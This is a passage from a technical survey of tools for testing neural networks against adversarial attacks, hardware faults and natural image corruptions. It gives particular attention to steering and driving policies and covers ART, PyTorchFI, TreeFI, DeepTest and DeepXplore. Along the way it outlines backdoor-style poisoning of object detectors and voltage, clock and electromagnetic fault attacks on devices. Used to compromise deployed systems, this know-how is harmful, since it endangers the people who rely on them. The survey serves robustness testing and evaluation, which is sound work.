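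ART's history probably explains some of this. IBM Research's post on an early release, *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, describes the library as "primarily intended" for visual recognition systems. The developers promised to extend it and have since done so, but mostly to other tasks in which a model maps a fixed input to an output that the tester can compare with a known answer.

The same pattern holds for ART's poisoning, extraction and inference attacks. Poisoning attacks on detectors plant a trigger in the training images. Armory's *Object Detection Poisoning* page describes one variant in which the attacker adds the trigger inside the boxes of some objects and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained detector then mislabels any object that carries the trigger. Related attacks make the detector miss objects or detect ones that aren't there. ART's inference attacks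 try to determine whether a record was in the training data, recover a missing attribute of a record, or reconstruct training examples. At least one of these attacks supports regression, since NewReleases' *ART 1.10.1* includes a fix to how attribute inference handles continuous labels.

### When a weak attack makes a model look robust

A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, because the tester can inspect the altered image, but a failed attack proves much less, since a better search might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is thus an upper limit on the true figure, and weaker attacks raise that limit. In the three-pixel example, a tester who tried one random pattern at $\varepsilon = 0.12$ would miss the weakness seven times out of eight, although FGSM would always find it.

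The quality of the library's code therefore affects the safety claim. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, drawn from ART, Foolbox, CleverHans, Torchattacks, DeepRobust and Adversarial Library, along with code from the attacks' inventors where it was available. It tested them against nine image classifiers, some with defences, and allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes (predictions) and backward passes (gradients).

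To score an attack, they plotted robust accuracy against $\varepsilon$ and measured the area $A$ under the curve. A strong attack makes the curve fall quickly and leaves a small area. For comparison they built an ideal attack, which takes for each image the smallest successful change that any implementation found. With $\rho$ for the model's accuracy on unaltered images, $\varepsilon_0$ for the budget at which the ideal attack defeats every image, and $A^*$ for the area under its curve, the attack's optimality is

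$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}.$$

An attack that matches the ideal scores 1, and one that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0. If $\rho$ is 0.9, $\varepsilon_0$ is 1, and the two areas are 0.6 and 0.3, the optimality is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. The final score is the average optimality over models.

The same attack could score very differently from one library to another. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Cinà and colleagues measured an optimality of 90.9% for the original code of APGD and 26% for ART's version, with a limit on the sum of all pixel changes. They traced most of the gap to ART's default of restarting the attack from five random points, while the original starts once. The restarts used up the fixed number of passes before the attack could try smaller changes.

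ART's version still worked, fooling the models on 98.8% of images when $\varepsilon$ had no limit, but it needed larger changes than necessary. A tester who sets the restarts to one, or who has no limit on passes, should see a smaller gap. The gap was also smaller when the budget limited the largest change to any pixel, at 97.5% against 77.5%. The comparison predates the current release of ART, although the notes for version 1.20.0 list no changes to existing attacks.

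The inventors' own code isn't always the best choice either. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the original APGD scored 36.2% under the Euclidean norm, while Adversarial Library's version scored 95.9%. The two versions use different losses by default. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors, including crashes in Torchattacks' DeepFool and in one of Foolbox's attacks.

Their study also suggests a simple check for silent failures. With no limit on $\varepsilon$, an attacker could replace the image with a different one, so a working attack should always succeed, and any failure is evidence of a problem with the attack rather than of a robust model. ART's DeepFool succeeded on only 84.9% of the CIFAR-10 images under the Euclidean norm, and Foolbox's version of an attack by Brendel and Bethge on 38.3%.

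*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) points to the European AI Act's robustness requirements for high-risk systems, which make the problem more pressing. None of the attacks in the benchmark matched the ideal combination, so it makes sense to run several and keep the worst result for each image. SecML-Torch makes part of this easier because a tester can run an attack with the library's own code or switch to Foolbox's. HEART, which extends ART, and Armory, which can draw attacks from it, need the same care because an unsuitable default in ART may carry over to both.

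AttackBench covers only gradient attacks on image classifiers, so it has no scores for HopSkipJump, patches, attacks on detectors, or attacks adapted to a steering network. A tester who adapts an attack to a steering network has to check separately that it works, for instance by confirming that it can push the steering angle to an extreme when $\varepsilon$ has no limit.

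## Tools that inject hardware and software faults into neural networks

A fault injector doesn't need a loss function or a correct answer to corrupt a network, so it should work as easily on a steering network as on a sign classifier. But developers have tried these tools mostly on classifiers, partly because it is easy to tell when a corrupted classifier has failed.

### Where the faults come from

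A computer stores each of a neural network's weights as a row of bits. A particle of cosmic radiation that strikes a memory chip can flip a bit without damaging the chip, which engineers call a soft error. Bits also flip more often in memory that runs at reduced voltage to save power. Ageing can damage memory permanently, leaving a bit stuck at 0 or 1 whatever the computer writes to it. An attacker with access to a device can briefly disturb its power supply or clock, a technique called glitching, so that the processor skips an instruction or computes a wrong result.

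Software bugs are harder to imitate because they vary so much. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) treats a software fault as a wrong output from one operation in the network, such as an addition or a convolution. It also assumes the fault is transient, so running the operation again would give the right result. These assumptions exclude bugs that give the same wrong result every time, as well as mistakes in the training code or the model's parameters.

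An injector writes a wrong number where the fault would have left one, without recreating any of these causes. The number can go into a weight or into a neuron, meaning a single value in a layer's output. The network recomputes its neurons for each input, so a corrupted neuron affects one input, while a corrupted weight affects every input until the program reloads the model. A lane-keeping policy with a corrupted weight would therefore output a bad steering angle on every frame instead of just one.

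### What one flipped bit does

Most networks train with 32-bit floating-point numbers. One bit holds the sign $s$, eight bits hold an exponent $E$ between 0 and 255, and the other 23 hold a fraction $F$ between 0 and 1. For ordinary values the number is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times (1+F).$$

A weight of 0.5 has $s = 0$, $E = 126$ and $F = 0$. Flipping the top exponent bit raises $E$ by 128 to 254, and the weight becomes $2^{127}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Flipping the last fraction bit raises $F$ by only $2^{-23}$, which adds about 0.00000006 to the weight.

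| Bit flipped in the weight 0.5 | New weight |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

The damage also depends on the original value. If the top exponent bit flips in a weight of 1, the weight becomes infinity. In a weight of 2, that bit is already set, so the flip clears it and the weight becomes 0.

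Even an enormous value may do no harm if it is negative, because many networks replace negative values with zero after each layer. Networks that store weights as small integers avoid such extreme values, since flipping one bit of an 8-bit integer changes it by at most 128.

### PyTorchFI and TensorFI

PyTorchFI works inside PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks. The tester gives the tool a model, and the tool runs one dummy input through it to record the number of layers and their sizes (Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues, *PyTorchFI*, 2020). The tester then chooses a fault, such as a random value, a zero or a single bit flip, and specifies its location by layer, feature map (one plane of the layer's output) and position within that map.

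PyTorchFI corrupts a neuron with a hook, a function that PyTorch calls each time a layer finishes its computation. The hook checks its list of fault locations for that layer and overwrites any listed values, so the next layer computes with the wrong numbers. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) explains that weights need no hook because they exist before the run starts, so the tool changes them in advance.

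With hooks, the tester doesn't have to rebuild the model. *MRFI* (2023), which describes another PyTorch injector, rejects adding or replacing layers because the tool would have to know how each layer works. Hooks are also fast. Mahmoud and colleagues tested 19 networks and found that runs with and without a fault differed by less than 10 milliseconds.

Google's TensorFlow framework did not let users change a network's computation graph (the operations and how data flows between them) after building it. Chen and colleagues' tool, TensorFI, therefore builds a second graph beside the first, with its own version of every operation. If the original graph computes (2 + 3) × 4 = 20 and the tester sets the addition to return zero, the second graph computes 0 × 4 = 0, and the tool compares the two outputs. The tester can corrupt one operation per run, one instance of each type of operation, or each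 operation with a chosen probability.

The copied operations run in Python rather than in TensorFlow's optimised code, which makes a run with injection 21 to 131 times slower than a normal one. Chen and colleagues still completed 10,000 injections in three to four hours for most of their models. Ares, an older tool, works with the Keras framework, but Mahmoud and colleagues note that a tester has to change Keras's inference code to inject faults during a run.

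PyTorchFI's five published demonstrations all involve image classification or object detection, and none involves control. Three concern image classifiers and their training, one concerns object detection, and the last uses faults to study which parts of an image matter to a classifier. In the largest, Mahmoud and colleagues flipped one bit in a random neuron more than 107 million times across six classifiers with 8-bit neurons. Slightly under 1% of the flips changed the predicted label. In the detection demonstration, they put a random value into one neuron per layer, and the detector reported many objects that weren't there.

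The tool itself accepts other networks, and Piazzesi and colleagues used it on their simulated driving agent. But the tool is dated. Its package page, RSim Research Group's *PyTorchFI*, lists version 0.6.0 with a copyright date of 2021, and the developers of the 2023 extension built their own branch because they found the original poorly suited to large test campaigns.

### How many faults to inject

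Testing every possible fault is rarely practical. *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, 2023) reports an exhaustive test of ResNet-20, a small image classifier with about 268,000 weights. Each weight has 32 bits, and each bit can stick at 0 or 1, which gives 17,174,144 faults. Injecting them all, with 10,000 test images per fault, took about 37 days.

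The alternative is to sample. *Statistical Fault Injection* (2009) set out how to calculate the number of faults needed for a chosen margin of error and level of confidence. The usual formula is

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2 \,\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p(1-p)}},$$

where $N$ is the number of possible faults, $e$ is the margin of error, $t$ depends on the confidence level, and $p$ is the expected share of faults that cause a failure. A tester who doesn't know $p$ sets it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

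For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, $e = 0.01$ and $t = 1.96$. When $N$ is very large, the formula reduces to

$$n \approx \frac{t^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.01^2} = 9{,}604.$$

For ResNet-20, which has 17 million possible faults, the exact sample size is 9,599 injections. A network a thousand times larger would need about five more. For 99% confidence, Ruospo and colleagues calculated that ResNet-20 needs 16,625 injections. These would take less than an hour at the speed of their full test.

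A margin of one percentage point is too wide if only about 1% of faults cause failures, as in the PyTorchFI experiment, because the tester could not distinguish a very reliable network from one that fails twice as often as expected. Measuring a failure rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 points takes about 19,000 injections, or about 960,000 if the tester keeps the cautious assumption of $p = 0.5$.

Also, the sample describes only the network as a whole, so a tester who wants to know which layer or bit to protect needs a separate sample for each combination of layer and bit position. For ResNet-20, Ruospo and colleagues calculated that this would take 4.9 million injections. They reduced the total to 207,837 by estimating $p$ for each bit position from how much flipping that bit changes the weights.

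TreeFI goes a step further and uses the value that the fault corrupts, since the same flip turns 0.5 into an astronomical number and 2 into zero. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, first record how often each value occurs in a layer. For each bit position, a regression tree (a model that repeatedly splits a range in two) then divides the values into intervals where a flip has a similar numerical effect. The number of injections in interval $k$ is proportional to

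$$W_k\sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)},$$

where $W_k$ is the share of values in the interval and $r_k$ is a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the size of the numerical change. Intervals that are common and hard to predict therefore get the most injections. The final estimate weights each interval's measured failure rate by $W_k$. If 95% of a layer's values lie where flips never change the label, and 5% lie where half of them do, the failure rate is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, however many injections each interval received.

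On ResNet8, which is small enough to test exhaustively for neuron faults, TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes. An earlier method that samples by layer and bit position needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours. Both stayed within the one-point margin, and TreeFI was more accurate around the most vulnerable bits. Across five classifiers, TreeFI needed on average 44.9 times fewer injections into neurons than the earlier method. The reduction was smaller for weights, at 11.2 times, because weights vary less.

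The risk score is a guess about the network's behaviour based on the size of a change, so a bad guess could make the stated margin too optimistic. Bires and colleagues tried 88 settings for the score on ResNet8, and 60 kept every result within the margin, including all the moderate settings, which they recommend. Speed matters even more for control, where each injection may require a whole simulated drive, but TreeFI's published tests cover only image classifiers.

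These percentages give the probability of a failure once a fault has occurred. Multiplying them by the rate at which faults occur gives the failure rate in service. Chen and colleagues cite a limit of ten failures per billion hours for the most safety-critical car systems. If a chip suffered 1,000 bit flips in a billion hours (an invented figure), a network that failed on 1% of them would reach that limit.

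### From software to real chips

PyTorchFI and TensorFI change numbers in a program without simulating how a chip computes them. Simulating the chip's circuits is more realistic but far slower. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches for systolic arrays, which are grids of small multiply-and-add units that pass numbers to their neighbours and are common in AI chips. It runs almost the whole network in PyTorch. When the run reaches the point chosen for the fault, the tool sends one small block of a matrix multiplication to a detailed simulation of the grid, flips a bit there, and returns the result to PyTorch.

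On average, this was only 6% slower than injecting faults in software alone. Simulating the first layer of a larger classifier, ResNet50, took 5.9 seconds on the isolated grid and an hour and 16 minutes on a model of the full chip. Averaged over grid sizes, simulating the isolated grid was 569 times as fast as simulating the full chip.

Across ten image classifiers, software-only injection gave a failure rate 5.3 times as high as circuit-level injection, because many circuit faults are cancelled inside the hardware, for instance when the grid multiplies a corrupted weight by zero. The ratio ranged from 1.6 for one network to almost 11 for another, so a tester can't correct software results by dividing them all by the same number. Some faults are worse in hardware. A wrong control signal in one unit can corrupt every unit below it in the same column, a pattern that a single bit flip in software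 doesn't reproduce.

*SPINE* (Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues, 2026) tests small satellite-image classifiers on a real microcontroller against faults that accumulate, as they would on a satellite that rarely reloads its model. The tool uses a debugger to flip one bit in a layer's weights, then runs every image in the dataset. If no label changes, it keeps the flip and adds another. Once a label changes, it logs the combination of flips, reloads the weights and starts again, until the layer has produced 100 wrong labels.

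The first layers were the most vulnerable. Networks with 4-bit weights also tolerated fewer flips when two weights were packed into each byte than when each weight had its own byte, because a flip in the unused half of a byte either does no harm or causes a crash that the system can detect. Guimarães and colleagues conclude that packing severely reduces reliability. That is true per flip, but packing also halves the memory exposed to radiation, so a packed network should suffer about half as many flips in the same time. The disadvantage over a mission is probably much smaller than their comparison implies.

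Physical tests can reveal failures that these simulations miss. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, applied single electromagnetic pulses to a small USB device that runs neural networks. At the most sensitive spots, 18–31% of pulses reduced an image classifier's accuracy to below 5%, and it stayed there until someone reloaded the model. The device kept returning answers without reporting an error. Other pulses made it hang. Pulses can disturb the chip's control logic as well as its numbers, and tools that flip bits in weights and neurons cannot imitate control-logic faults. The researchers caution that their tests show the kinds of failure to expect, but not how often radiation would cause them.

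| Level | Example | What the tester corrupts | Main cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorchFI, TensorFI, MRFI | Weights, neurons or operation outputs | Little for PyTorchFI, a large slowdown for TensorFI | How the chip stores and computes the numbers |
| Circuit | ENFOR-SA | Registers and control signals in the multiplication grid | A detailed model of the grid | Memory and the rest of the chip |
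| Program on a real processor | SPINE | Stored weights, one flip after another | A full pass through the dataset after each flip | Faults outside the weights |
| Physical disturbance | Electromagnetic pulses | Whatever the pulse reaches | Laboratory equipment and a real device | Knowledge of which bit changed |

### Why a changed label suits classifiers

PyTorchFI's classifier tests, TreeFI, ENFOR-SA and SPINE all count a failure when the top label changes. This test oracle is convenient because the tester only has to run the network with and without a fault and compare the two labels, without choosing a tolerance. It also reflects how people use a classifier, since a fault that lowers the top label's score from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't matter if that label still ranks first.

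In the *TensorFI* experiments, Chen and colleagues tested a driving model from comma.ai alongside ten classifiers. They had to define failure separately for the driving model, and counted any fault that moved the steering angle by more than a set threshold, using thresholds of 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees. With one bit flip per run, the driving model failed more often than the classifiers. They explain that a classifier can still give the right answer after a large numerical error if the ranking of its scores stays the same, whereas the same error directly changes a steering angle.

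The comparison depends on the threshold. Even without faults, the model's steering angle differed from the human driver's by 12.6 degrees on average, so the strictest threshold is only slightly above the model's ordinary error. The test was also open-loop and used ten recorded inputs per model, and Chen and colleagues did not try to determine which failures would be dangerous.

In a closed loop, a tester has to compare the outcomes of the faulty and fault-free drives instead of comparing them frame by frame, because the two cars soon receive different images.

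### Faults in a controller that learns

One study does measure the outcome of control. In *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) glitched the voltage and clock of a microcontroller running a reinforcement-learning agent. They list no earlier fault attacks on reinforcement learning, but they cite two studies, from 2021 and 2022, of accidental hardware faults in learned navigation.

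Q-learning estimates the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. In its simplest form, the agent keeps these estimates in a table and chooses the action with the highest value. After receiving reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, it updates the entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Slooff and colleagues tested five versions. Three use tables; one of these is designed to cope with an uncertain environment, and another has added protection against faults. The fourth replaces the table with a weighted sum of features, and the fifth uses a small neural network. All five first had to cross a four-by-four grid without falling into a hole. A table-based agent then controlled the traffic lights at a simulated junction and kept learning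 as it worked.

In every version, glitches could corrupt what the agent learned or change the action it chose. The version built for uncertain environments had no protection against these glitches. The researchers do not rank the versions, because they searched for faults differently in each.

Whether an error in the table was finite mattered more than its size. At the junction $\alpha$ was 0.1, so each update kept 90% of the old value, and about a tenth of a finite error would remain after 22 updates of the same entry. An infinite error stays infinite after every such update, and the maximum in the update copies it to any state from which the agent reaches the corrupted one.

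Slooff and colleagues glitched the traffic controller until one infinite value appeared in its table, then stopped. Accumulated waiting time rose from about 133 seconds to about 19,500, a factor of 148, and did not recover for the rest of the 100-episode run. The number of halted vehicles rose from about seven to 35. Only about 20 of the table's 512 entries were corrupted, so a tester who counted wrong entries, as one counts wrong labels, would have reported a 4% error rate. These figures are averages of three runs on one simulated junction, but all three runs showed the same collapse.

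Changing the controller's decisions directly was much harder. With learning switched off, no voltage glitch reliably made it choose the wrong light phase, and most attempts in the main search crashed the device. The attacks also required physical access, and the researchers' software signalled when the target calculation began. A real attacker would have to work out that timing another way.

The protected version keeps three copies of the table, chooses actions by majority vote, and after each update resets any copy that disagrees with the other two. Of 200 glitched updates of the traffic controller, 72 corrupted the table and 128 halted the device. The vote corrected all 72 corrupted tables. It cannot catch a wrong reward, because all three copies receive the same one. The researchers did not glitch the voting step at the junction or measure traffic during these attacks. They suggest also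 rejecting infinite values before storing them in the table, but have not tested this.

A halt is at least easy to detect. For an image classifier, restarting the device and running the image again may be enough. But traffic keeps arriving while a traffic-light controller restarts, so the junction would need a safe fallback, such as a fixed light cycle.

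## Tools that apply natural corruptions and check expected relations between outputs

Fog, rain and camera noise change the image a network receives, but not its weights. The easiest way to test a network against them is to add an artificial version, such as synthetic fog, to photographs that people have already labelled, and keep the labels.

### Corruption suites

Such tests are usually modeled on ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced this benchmark, which applies 15 types of corruption to the validation photographs of ImageNet. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 altered versions. Developers should not train classifiers on these corruptions, because the benchmark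 measures how a classifier handles changes absent from its training data.

Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare across types. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an older image classifier. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

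$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

A classifier can improve this score just by making fewer mistakes on clean photographs, so a relative version first subtracts the clean error from every term. Suppose (with invented numbers) that AlexNet gets 44% of clean photographs wrong, and 55, 62, 70, 78 and 85% of foggy ones as the fog thickens, which add up to 350. A newer classifier gets 24% of the clean ones wrong, and 30, 36, 44, 54 and 66% of the foggy ones, which add up to 230. Its corruption error is 230/350, or 66%. But fog added 110 points to its errors and 130 to AlexNet's, so its relative corruption error is 110/130, or 85%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in real classifiers. ResNet-50 had an mCE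 of 76.7%, yet relative robustness had barely changed since AlexNet.

The mCE gives all 15 corruption types equal weight, although Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the world. The 15 types include frosted glass but not rain. Anyone testing a street camera should probably choose other types and weights.

For detectors, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 corruptions to three standard datasets. They average the detector's precision $P_{c,s}$ over all types and severities, then divide by its precision on clean images:

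$$\mathrm{mPC} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s}, \qquad \mathrm{rPC} = \frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Michaelis and colleagues found that artificial corruptions cut the average precision of the detector Faster R-CNN on street scenes from 36.4 to 12.2, about a third of its original value. On a dataset of simpler pictures, the detector kept 60% of its precision. Detectors that did better on the artificial corruptions were also more robust in real rain, snow and fog, which is some evidence that artificial corruptions are a useful substitute for real ones in testing.

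### The tools in use now

Michaelis and colleagues released the corruptions as a Python package, imagecorruptions, and their evaluation code became part of mmdetection, a widely used detection toolbox. NRTK is newer and broader. Its first stable release, *v1.0.0*, has 27 image changes, including haze, water droplets on the lens, and blur computed from the physics of a camera's optics. A tester can vary a setting across a range, instead of using five fixed severities, to find how much haze makes a detector start to fail.

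NRTK has adapters for classification and detection, and this release covers only still images, with video planned. Its developer, Kitware, describes the same focus in its *CDAO JATIC*. NRTK can also call Albumentations, a general library of image changes, and Kitware has maintained its own copy since October 2025. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) presents the toolkit as a way to find where a model needs deeper evaluation, not as a replacement for operational testing.

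A tester could run any of these filters on a driving policy's camera images, one frame at a time. But ImageNet-C, for example, draws a new fog cloud for each image. At 30 frames per second the fog would flicker, unlike real fog, and a policy that uses several frames might fail because of the flicker.

### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

Keeping the original label is safe only if the corruption doesn't change the correct answer. Thick enough fog, for example, hides a stop sign completely, and nobody has labelled the new image. Software testers call this the oracle problem because they can easily generate inputs but cannot specify the correct output for each one.

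Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by checking how the output responds to a change of input. *DeepRoad* (2018) illustrates it with a program that computes sines. A tester may not know the sine of 0.5, but does know that $\sin(-x) = -\sin(x)$. If the program returns 0.479 for 0.5 and anything but −0.479 for −0.5, it has a bug. In general, as Gross and colleagues define it, a metamorphic relation for a program $P$ has the form

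$$r_i(x, y) \implies r_o\big(P(x), P(y)\big),$$

so whenever two inputs stand in the relation $r_i$, their outputs must stand in the relation $r_o$. In their 2019 review, Sherin and colleagues found this to be the most popular technique for testing machine-learning programs.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's second benchmark, ImageNet-P, uses the same principle. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames in which, for instance, the picture slowly tilts. It then counts how often the predicted label changes from one frame to the next, which can be done without knowing what the photograph shows. If the label changes three times in 31 frames, the flip probability is 3/30, or 10%.

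Passing such a test is weak evidence that a program is correct. A program that returns zero for every input satisfies the sine relation, and a classifier that labels every photograph "toucan" has a flip probability of zero. A steering network that always steers straight ahead would pass any test that requires the same angle in rain and sunshine.

### Differential testing and DeepXplore

Differential testing means running several models on the same input and checking whether their outputs disagree. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) calls it a pseudo-oracle, because a disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong but not which one.

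Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, automated the search for disagreements. Their tool starts from an unlabelled picture on which all the models agree, picks one model $j$ at random, and changes the picture by gradient steps to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to the agreed label $c$. Suppose three sign classifiers all give "stop" a probability of 0.9. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and the last term left out, the objective is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. The tool darkens the picture until the probabilities are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, which raises the objective to 1.3. If the third classifier now gives "speed limit" the highest probability, the tool saves the picture as a test case.

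The last term is there to make the errors varied. It raises the output $f_n$ of a neuron that no test has yet activated. Pei and colleagues measure progress by neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test input:

$$\mathrm{NC}(T, t) = \frac{\big|\{\,n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}\big|}{|N|}.$$

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs activates. If a picture activates five of a network's eight neurons, the coverage is 62.5%. The idea comes from code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a test suite runs. Code coverage is useless for neural networks because almost any input runs every line. Ten random inputs gave 100% code coverage on all of Pei and colleagues' networks, but never more than 34% neuron coverage at an activation threshold of 0.75.

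The tests covered 15 networks, three for each of five datasets: handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs, recorded driving, PDF files and Android apps. For the driving networks, the tool could change the lighting or add black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens. It found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements per driving network, starting from 2,000 pictures for each.

The method misses any mistake that all the models share. Pei and colleagues consider such mistakes unlikely because developers usually build and train their networks independently. This argument is less convincing for their own driving networks, which were all variants of Nvidia's DAVE-2 design and were trained on the same recordings.

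### DeepTest

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) needs only one network at a time because it checks outputs against a metamorphic relation instead of comparing models. The paper tests three steering networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had placed well in a Udacity contest. DeepTest applies nine kinds of image change, including blur, rotation, fog and rain, and combines them using a greedy search that keeps an image if it activates new neurons. Starting from 100 recorded images, the search raised one network's neuron coverage from 46% to 88%.

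The simplest relation would require the same angle before and after the change, but small differences are harmless. Tian and colleagues therefore accept the angle $\theta_{t}$ for the altered image if

$$(\hat\theta - \theta_{t})^2 \le \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}},$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the human driver's angle and $\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images. Strictly speaking, this is a test against an inherited label, since it compares the new output with the human's angle and not with the network's first answer.

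Steering angles run from −25° to 25°, and the researchers scale them to between −1 and 1. Chauffeur's mean squared error was 0.06. With $\lambda = 5$, the setting for the main results, the limit is $5 \times 0.06 = 0.30$, so DeepTest reports an error only if the angle is off by more than $\sqrt{0.30} \times 25°$, or about 14°. If the human steered 2° one way and the network steers 13° the other way in artificial rain, the difference is 15° and DeepTest reports it. The limit grows with the network's error, so Epoch, the least accurate of the three networks, could be off by almost 18° before DeepTest reports an error.

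DeepTest reported 6,339 errors at this setting, and Tian and colleagues judged 130 of them to be false alarms. The total is hard to interpret because 4,112 of the errors come from Rambo in fog and may be one weakness counted thousands of times. Error counts also depend on $\lambda$. The count for rain falls from 6,133 to 63 as $\lambda$ goes from 1 to 10.

Retraining Epoch with some of the foggy and rainy pictures cut its squared error from 0.18 to 0.10 on pictures made with the same fog effect. This may not help in other kinds of bad weather, since earlier studies cited by Michaelis and colleagues found that training on one distortion rarely helps with another. *DeepRoad* later used a generative network instead of filters to make weather images. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) rates these images above DeepTest's, but notes the drawback that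 the generator must be trained first.

### Whether neuron coverage predicts faults

A line of code that no test has run may hide a bug. The analogy with neurons is weak because a network computes every neuron's output for every input, whether or not that output exceeds the threshold.

In Pei and colleagues' own three trials on handwritten digits, adding the coverage term made the pictures more varied but reduced the number of disagreements, for example from 871 to 776. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) later argued that tools of this kind probably find faults because they search for adversarial inputs, not because their coverage is high.

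Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested this directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified two standard attacks by adding a term that spreads activity over more neurons, and generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, two of which predict steering angles. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the attacks' success in only two of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found a correlation of −0.54 between a more elaborate coverage criterion and the share of adversarial inputs in a test set.

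These studies count successful attacks as faults, so they don't show whether coverage predicts other kinds of fault. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared coverage with the number of faults that test sets revealed, and also concluded that coverage is "not a good indicator of fault detection".

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes newer criteria based on groups of neurons, clusters of outputs or paths through several layers. But according to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), one of the leading ones, NLC, does not qualify as a coverage criterion because its values have no upper bound, so there is no total to measure coverage against.

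In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested old and new coverage criteria on transformer-based language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, so coverage mostly reflected how novel the inputs were. In most configurations, it did track the variety of a test set. Testers can therefore treat low coverage as a sign that their inputs are too alike, but high coverage is poor evidence that the model is safe.

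### Driving models tested without driving

Neither DeepTest nor DeepXplore ran a policy for even one episode, although *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* includes DeepTest and DeepRoad among methods for testing policies. In the DeepTest paper, Tian and colleagues call steering "a regression task", meaning the prediction of a number, and test it as one. In the DeepXplore paper, Pei and colleagues report an accuracy of more than 99.9% for their steering networks, calculated as one minus the mean squared error. By this measure, a network that never turned the wheel would score 99% on a road where the correct angle was always 0.1 to one side or the other.

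Pei and colleagues' best-known example is a pair of pictures of the same bend. The network outputs a left turn for the original and a right turn for a slightly darker copy, and the caption describes the car crashing into the guardrail. The network did produce the wrong steering angle, but Pei and colleagues inferred the crash from a single frame, without driving a real or simulated car.

Some of these networks used more than one image. Rambo takes the differences between three consecutive frames, and Chauffeur uses features from the previous 100. But the frames came from a human's drive, so all these tests were open-loop. The size of an error on one frame does not reliably predict what happens on the road.

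For example, Chauffeur could steer 3° too far left on every frame without DeepTest reporting anything, since the limit is 14°. On a straight road, that error would move a car with 2.7 metres between its axles about a metre sideways in the first ten metres, but the next recorded picture would still show the road from the human driver's position.

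## What happens when classification tools are applied to a driving agent

Piazzesi and colleagues applied tools made for classifiers to Learning by Cheating, an agent that drives a car in CARLA, an open-source simulator with towns, traffic, pedestrians and weather. They altered the agent's camera images with ART and corrupted its neurons and weights with PyTorchFI. They judged the outcome by whether the car arrived or crashed, so the experiment measured the tools' effects on a control task in closed loop.

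### Fitting the agent into a classifier's wrapper

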